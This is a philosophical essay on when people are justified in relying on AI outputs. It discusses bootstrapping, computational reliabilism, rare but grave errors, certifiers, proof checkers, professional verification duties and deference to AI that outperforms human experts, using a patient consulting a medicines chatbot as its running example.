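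In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) describes Raymond, who visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and the stranger says yes. If all three kinds are equally common, the chance that the stranger is a knight rises only from 33 to 40 per cent, and the chance that he is a knave rises by the same amount, because half the fools would have said no.

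A track record can be circular in a less obvious way. Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable, although she has no evidence that it is. Whenever the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right on that occasion. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she would have recorded the same perfect score if it had been stuck. Perception, induction and the gauge are all reliable, so process reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion is justified. Vogel called her procedure bootstrapping and took the case to show that reliabilism is mistaken.

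Stewart Cohen argued that this problem affects every theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable. We could instead require them to know it first. But to find out that the gauge is reliable, Roxanne would need another source, such as a dipstick, and she would first have to know that her eyes are reliable when she reads it. She would eventually run out of sources, and so she would know nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most philosophers would rather accept that knowledge is too easy to get than that it is impossible.

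Barnett defends a qualified version of the view that Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she believes a gauge she has no reason to think reliable. On this view, using a source to assess itself is not a special kind of mistake, because nobody should believe an unverified source about anything. This is awkward for anti-reductionists about testimony, who hold that a hearer may believe a stranger without evidence that he is reliable. They have to explain why she can't then establish his reliability from his own statements.

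The patient can avoid bootstrapping without solving this puzzle. The puzzle is hardest for perception and memory, because we can't test them without relying on them. But people can test a chatbot's answers against pharmacists' advice and clinical trials.

Circularity can return when developers use one AI system to mark another's answers. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that such evaluation becomes "self-licensing", and offers this as the underlying cause of some known biases, such as models' tendency to prefer their own outputs. Calling the evaluation self-licensing goes too far if someone has measured how often the marker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, and a second system accepts 95 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. The accepted answers are then right 97.7 per cent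 of the time, just enough for the patient. If the second system shares most of the chatbot's mistakes, and so accepts 80 per cent of its wrong answers, the figure is only 91.4 per cent. To find out which case applies, someone has to compare both systems with a source that doesn't share their errors.

### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed computational reliabilism in *Grounds for trust* (2018) because nobody can follow every step of a large computer simulation. On their theory, a person can still be justified in believing a simulation's result if the process that produced it is reliable. But they also want people to be able to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable, which Roxanne can't do.

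They listed four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation: verification shows whether a program calculates correctly, and validation shows whether its results fit the world. The second is robustness analysis, which shows whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions. The other two are how earlier uses of the method turned out and what experts in the field know about it.

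*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general and sorts the evidence into three types of reliability indicator. Technical indicators, such as error rates, concern performance. Scientific indicators concern how developers have built scientific concepts and theories into the system. Social indicators include clinical trials, replication and public debate. For a medicines chatbot, the technical indicators would include its test score, and the scientific ones would include whether "safe" means that two drugs never interact or only that they don't interact at normal doses.

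Durán uses an example to show why high accuracy isn't enough to justify relying on an AI output. In 2016 two researchers reported that a neural network could tell criminals from other people by their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. That accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial features between the training and test pictures. The researchers had built no account of crime into the system, and there had been no later scientific debate that could support their claim.

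*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another indicator, complementarity, which means that a person and a system do better together than either does alone. This is useful because people can get bad results from a good system, as members of the public did when they used accurate chatbots to identify medical conditions.

### Rare but grave errors

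The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a single error can be so serious that we should stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if the error hardly changes the algorithm's truth ratio. Durán discusses the European rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software failed because a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest value that the space allotted to it could hold. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, so if we count only how often it had worked, it was still reliable after the explosion.

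Durán replies that how people should respond to such errors depends on how the errors arose. He suggests running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error doesn't recur, it was probably bad luck, and they can keep regarding the algorithm as reliable. If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, they should suspend judgement until someone adapts the system or the old conditions return. If they were using a poor indicator, such as the accuracy of the network that judged faces, they should replace it as soon as a better one is available.

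Sometimes a needed indicator is missing because nobody has thought of it. Durán's example is NarxCare, software that scores patients for misuse of prescription drugs. It flagged a woman named Kathryn as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. In such cases, Durán would let the relevant community overrule the other indicators, for example after doctors have looked at the patient's medical history.

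These replies are only partly convincing. An error that doesn't recur can do as much harm as one that does. A chatbot that called a dangerous pair of drugs safe in one run out of 30, at random, would nearly always give the right answer on a second try, but its error rate would still be too high for the patient. And if doctors have to catch NarxCare's mistakes, which Kathryn's doctors had not checked for, then the reliability belongs to the doctors and the software together, not to the software alone.

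It helps to distinguish the frequency of errors from their severity. Suppose that one system makes an error causing 40 units of harm in 1 per cent of its answers, and another makes an error causing 4,000 units in 0.1 per cent. The second system has the better truth ratio, but it causes ten times as much harm on average. Humphreys is therefore right that counting errors isn't enough. A person can accept this and still call the second system reliable, meaning that it has a high truth ratio, while refusing to rely on it.

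A grave error may also reveal a set of cases in which the system fails. The Ariane 5 software would have failed on every flight with the same trajectory, so its truth ratio over the cases that now mattered was close to zero. Other grave errors do not show such a general failure. BenevolentAI, a company that uses AI to look for drugs, identified an arthritis drug as a treatment for Covid-19. The drug worked well, but it can make other infections more likely, which is dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Durán thinks, reasonably, that the system remains reliable for everyone else.

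### Why trust in people returns

Most users can't assess these indicators themselves. A patient who doesn't know what a robustness analysis is will learn nothing from reading one.

Schmidt and Blatt add that the same output can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. Their example is a robot that helps the police explore buildings that may contain radioactive material. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also draws a radiation map that its developers designed for solid sources. An officer who doesn't know this could misread the map in a laboratory where someone has spilled a radioactive liquid.

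Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most people need certifiers, institutions that assess systems by recognised standards under the oversight of other experts. Certifiers need a description of the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt also want certifiers to examine how people use the system and make sure users are properly trained.

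Suppose that a certifier tests 400 of the chatbot's answers about rare drugs, picked at random, and finds two errors. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is then about 1.6 per cent, which meets the patient's threshold. But she learns this from a sentence on a web page, and she couldn't have judged the test even if she had seen it. Her evidence that the chatbot is reliable is therefore testimony, and she has to assess the certifier as she would any other informant. She needs to know whether its staff are competent, whether the chatbot's developer is paying them, and which questions they tested.

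She began with one source she couldn't check and now has two, but she is better placed to assess the certifier than the chatbot. The certifier has a name and a history, rivals can repeat its tests, and she can find out who pays it. If it made up its results, it would betray her trust, which the chatbot can't do. One honestly run test can also support thousands of answers, so she doesn't have to find a new person to trust for each question.

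She should also be careful not to take an approval to mean more than the certifier intended. Williams (2026) reports in *From Process to Evidence* that approval by the technology division of New York's courts means that an AI tool is technologically safe to use, not that it is suitable for any particular task.

Approvals can also get distorted on the way to the user. If the certifier's result reaches the patient through the developer, an app shop and a clinic's leaflet, each with a 98 per cent chance of passing it on accurately, it has only a 94 per cent chance of arriving intact. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that people have to trust every intermediary who relays a bare approval, whereas anyone competent along the way can examine a reason. If the leaflet links to the certifier's full report, the patient can bypass the intermediaries, and her pharmacist can read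 the report for her.

### Substitutes for checking

A second source can sometimes replace a check, as long as its errors are independent of the first source's. If the patient initially thinks "safe" and "unsafe" equally likely, and each source is right 90 per cent of the time, an answer they agree on has a 98.8 per cent chance of being right. That passes her threshold, which neither source would have passed alone.

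In mathematics and programming, people can use a proof checker, a program that takes a proof in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker tests the proof itself, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician, a chatbot or a lucky guess. The part of the program that checks the steps is usually small enough for experts to inspect, so users can accept a proof from a system whose workings nobody understands and whose past proofs were mostly wrong.

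Readers of a computer-checked proof still have to trust that the checker has no bugs that matter, that the computer ran it properly, and that the proof uses only axioms they accept. A more likely problem is that the formal statement doesn't mean what they think it means. In the proof checker Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. A reader who overlooks this could take a correct proof to establish something false. The checker can't compare the formal statement with the intended one, so someone has to do it.

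A valid proof about a program may still rest on assumptions that don't fit the world. Durán states that formal verification would have detected the fault in Ariane 5, but that depends on what the engineers asked the verifier to prove. If they had assumed that the velocity would stay within Ariane 4's range, they could have proved that the number would always fit, and the rocket would still have been lost. Similarly, a proof checker can't establish whether the patient's medicines are safe together. It could show that an app always displays the entry in the interaction table, but the entry might be a misprint.

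Professional duties give someone a reason to check on another person's behalf. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers who use generative AI to have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations". How much they should independently verify depends on the tool and the task, and they may do less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". This is close to the decision rule that a check is worth making when an error is likely enough or harmful enough.

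But a lawyer can follow this advice well only if she knows how often the tool makes mistakes, and Williams found that such evidence hardly exists. The studies he cites found error rates of 58 to 82 per cent for general-purpose models answering questions about case law, and 17 to 33 per cent for commercial research tools, though newer models have since replaced those tested. Each study covered particular tools at one time, and none measured how serious the errors were or how easily a lawyer would notice them. Without better evidence, institutions have left users to measure reliability themselves. New York's guidance tells legal aid programmes to track their own error rates, and at least one judge has run improvised experiments during a case.

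Even a careful reader also can't find every kind of mistake. A lawyer can look up each case that a draft cites and discover that one doesn't exist. But if the draft leaves out the decision that ought to settle the matter, she can't tell from reading it, and Williams observes that she can find the gap only by redoing the research. The same would be true if a chatbot correctly described two minor side effects and left out the dangerous one.

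Part 161, a rule the New York courts adopted in 2026, includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. The model rule requires anyone who files a document, including people without lawyers, to review it carefully and ensure that it contains no fabricated material. People without lawyers are the least able to do this. A professional's duty protects her client because she has the training to check and a licence to lose. A layman may have neither, so the same duty gives him a reason to check but doesn't make him able to.

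### Deferring to AI that does better than people

Some AI systems are better than human experts at particular tasks, such as detecting certain diseases in medical images. *Epistemic Deference to AI* examines the view, which it calls AI preemptionism, that users of such systems should replace their own reasons with the system's output. The main argument for this view, drawn from work by Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski on human authorities, is that if a source is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its answer rather than combining it with your own opinion.

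Suppose that a system is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 80, and that their errors are independent. They should disagree in about 23 cases, and the system will be right in 19 of those. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would raise the number of cases the doctor gets right from 80 to 87 or 88, and always deferring to the system would raise it to 95.

The argument is sound as long as she can't tell in which disagreements she is right. But suppose that in three of the four cases where she is right and the system is wrong, she knows something about the patient that the system wasn't given. If she overrules it in those cases only, she will be right 98 times. So the paper objects that even a superior source may not have considered every reason a user has. It adds that people may assume a successful system has already taken their reasons into account, and that they may give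 up their own grounds for a view without gaining new ones, because the system produces only a verdict. This last objection is weaker against a chatbot that gives reasons the user can assess.

The paper therefore recommends treating an output as a weighty reason to combine with one's own reasons. Users should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but hold back when the question lies outside the area where the system has been validated, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have a relevant reason that the system probably didn't consider.

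This is better advice than complete deference, although the two hardly differ for someone with no opinion of her own. The patient knows no pharmacology, so if the chatbot has proved reliable on questions like hers, she should usually accept its answer. She may still realize that she forgot to mention her kidney disease, which is a good reason to ask again. But she will need a certifier to tell her which kinds of questions the chatbot has proved reliable on.

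Deferring to a system can also do harm that no single user will notice. People who always accept its answers may lose the ability to judge them, and the paper counts keeping users engaged as an advantage of its own view. Testers need people with that ability because they often have to compare a system's answers with experts' judgments. If pharmacists came to answer every question by asking the chatbot, a tester who compared its answers with theirs would find almost perfect agreement because both sets of answers came from the chatbot. Roxanne likewise never found a mistake in her fuel gauge because she checked it only against its own readings.
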